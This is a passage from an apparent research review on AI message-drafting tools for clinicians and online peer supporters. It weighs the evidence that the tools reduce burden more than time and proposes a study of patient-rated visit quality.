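As the previous section described, drafting tools have mostly not saved clinicians time. There is stronger evidence that they save energy, since Guo and colleagues report that many clinicians in the pilots felt less burdened anyway. Writing sympathetic replies does seem to be tiring, as empathy declined over a single session in the TalkLife trial. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing tool for people who offer support in online mental health communities, AI help eased some of the emotional burden for the 15 participants. They still wanted to decide what to say, and worried that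 the help would make their support seem less authentic.

Those volunteers were trying to write with empathy every time, whereas clinicians often aren't. The oncologists in the Boston study wrote very short replies when unaided, and a two-line reply takes little empathic effort, so a draft can't save much of it. The relief that clinicians report may come mostly from having text to start from.

No study appears to have measured what happens in the visits. A clinic could fill any spare time with more appointments or messages, and a less tired doctor may not be more attentive. Researchers could test the argument directly by collecting patients' CARE ratings of their visits before and after a clinic introduces drafts, and comparing them with ratings from similar clinics without drafts.
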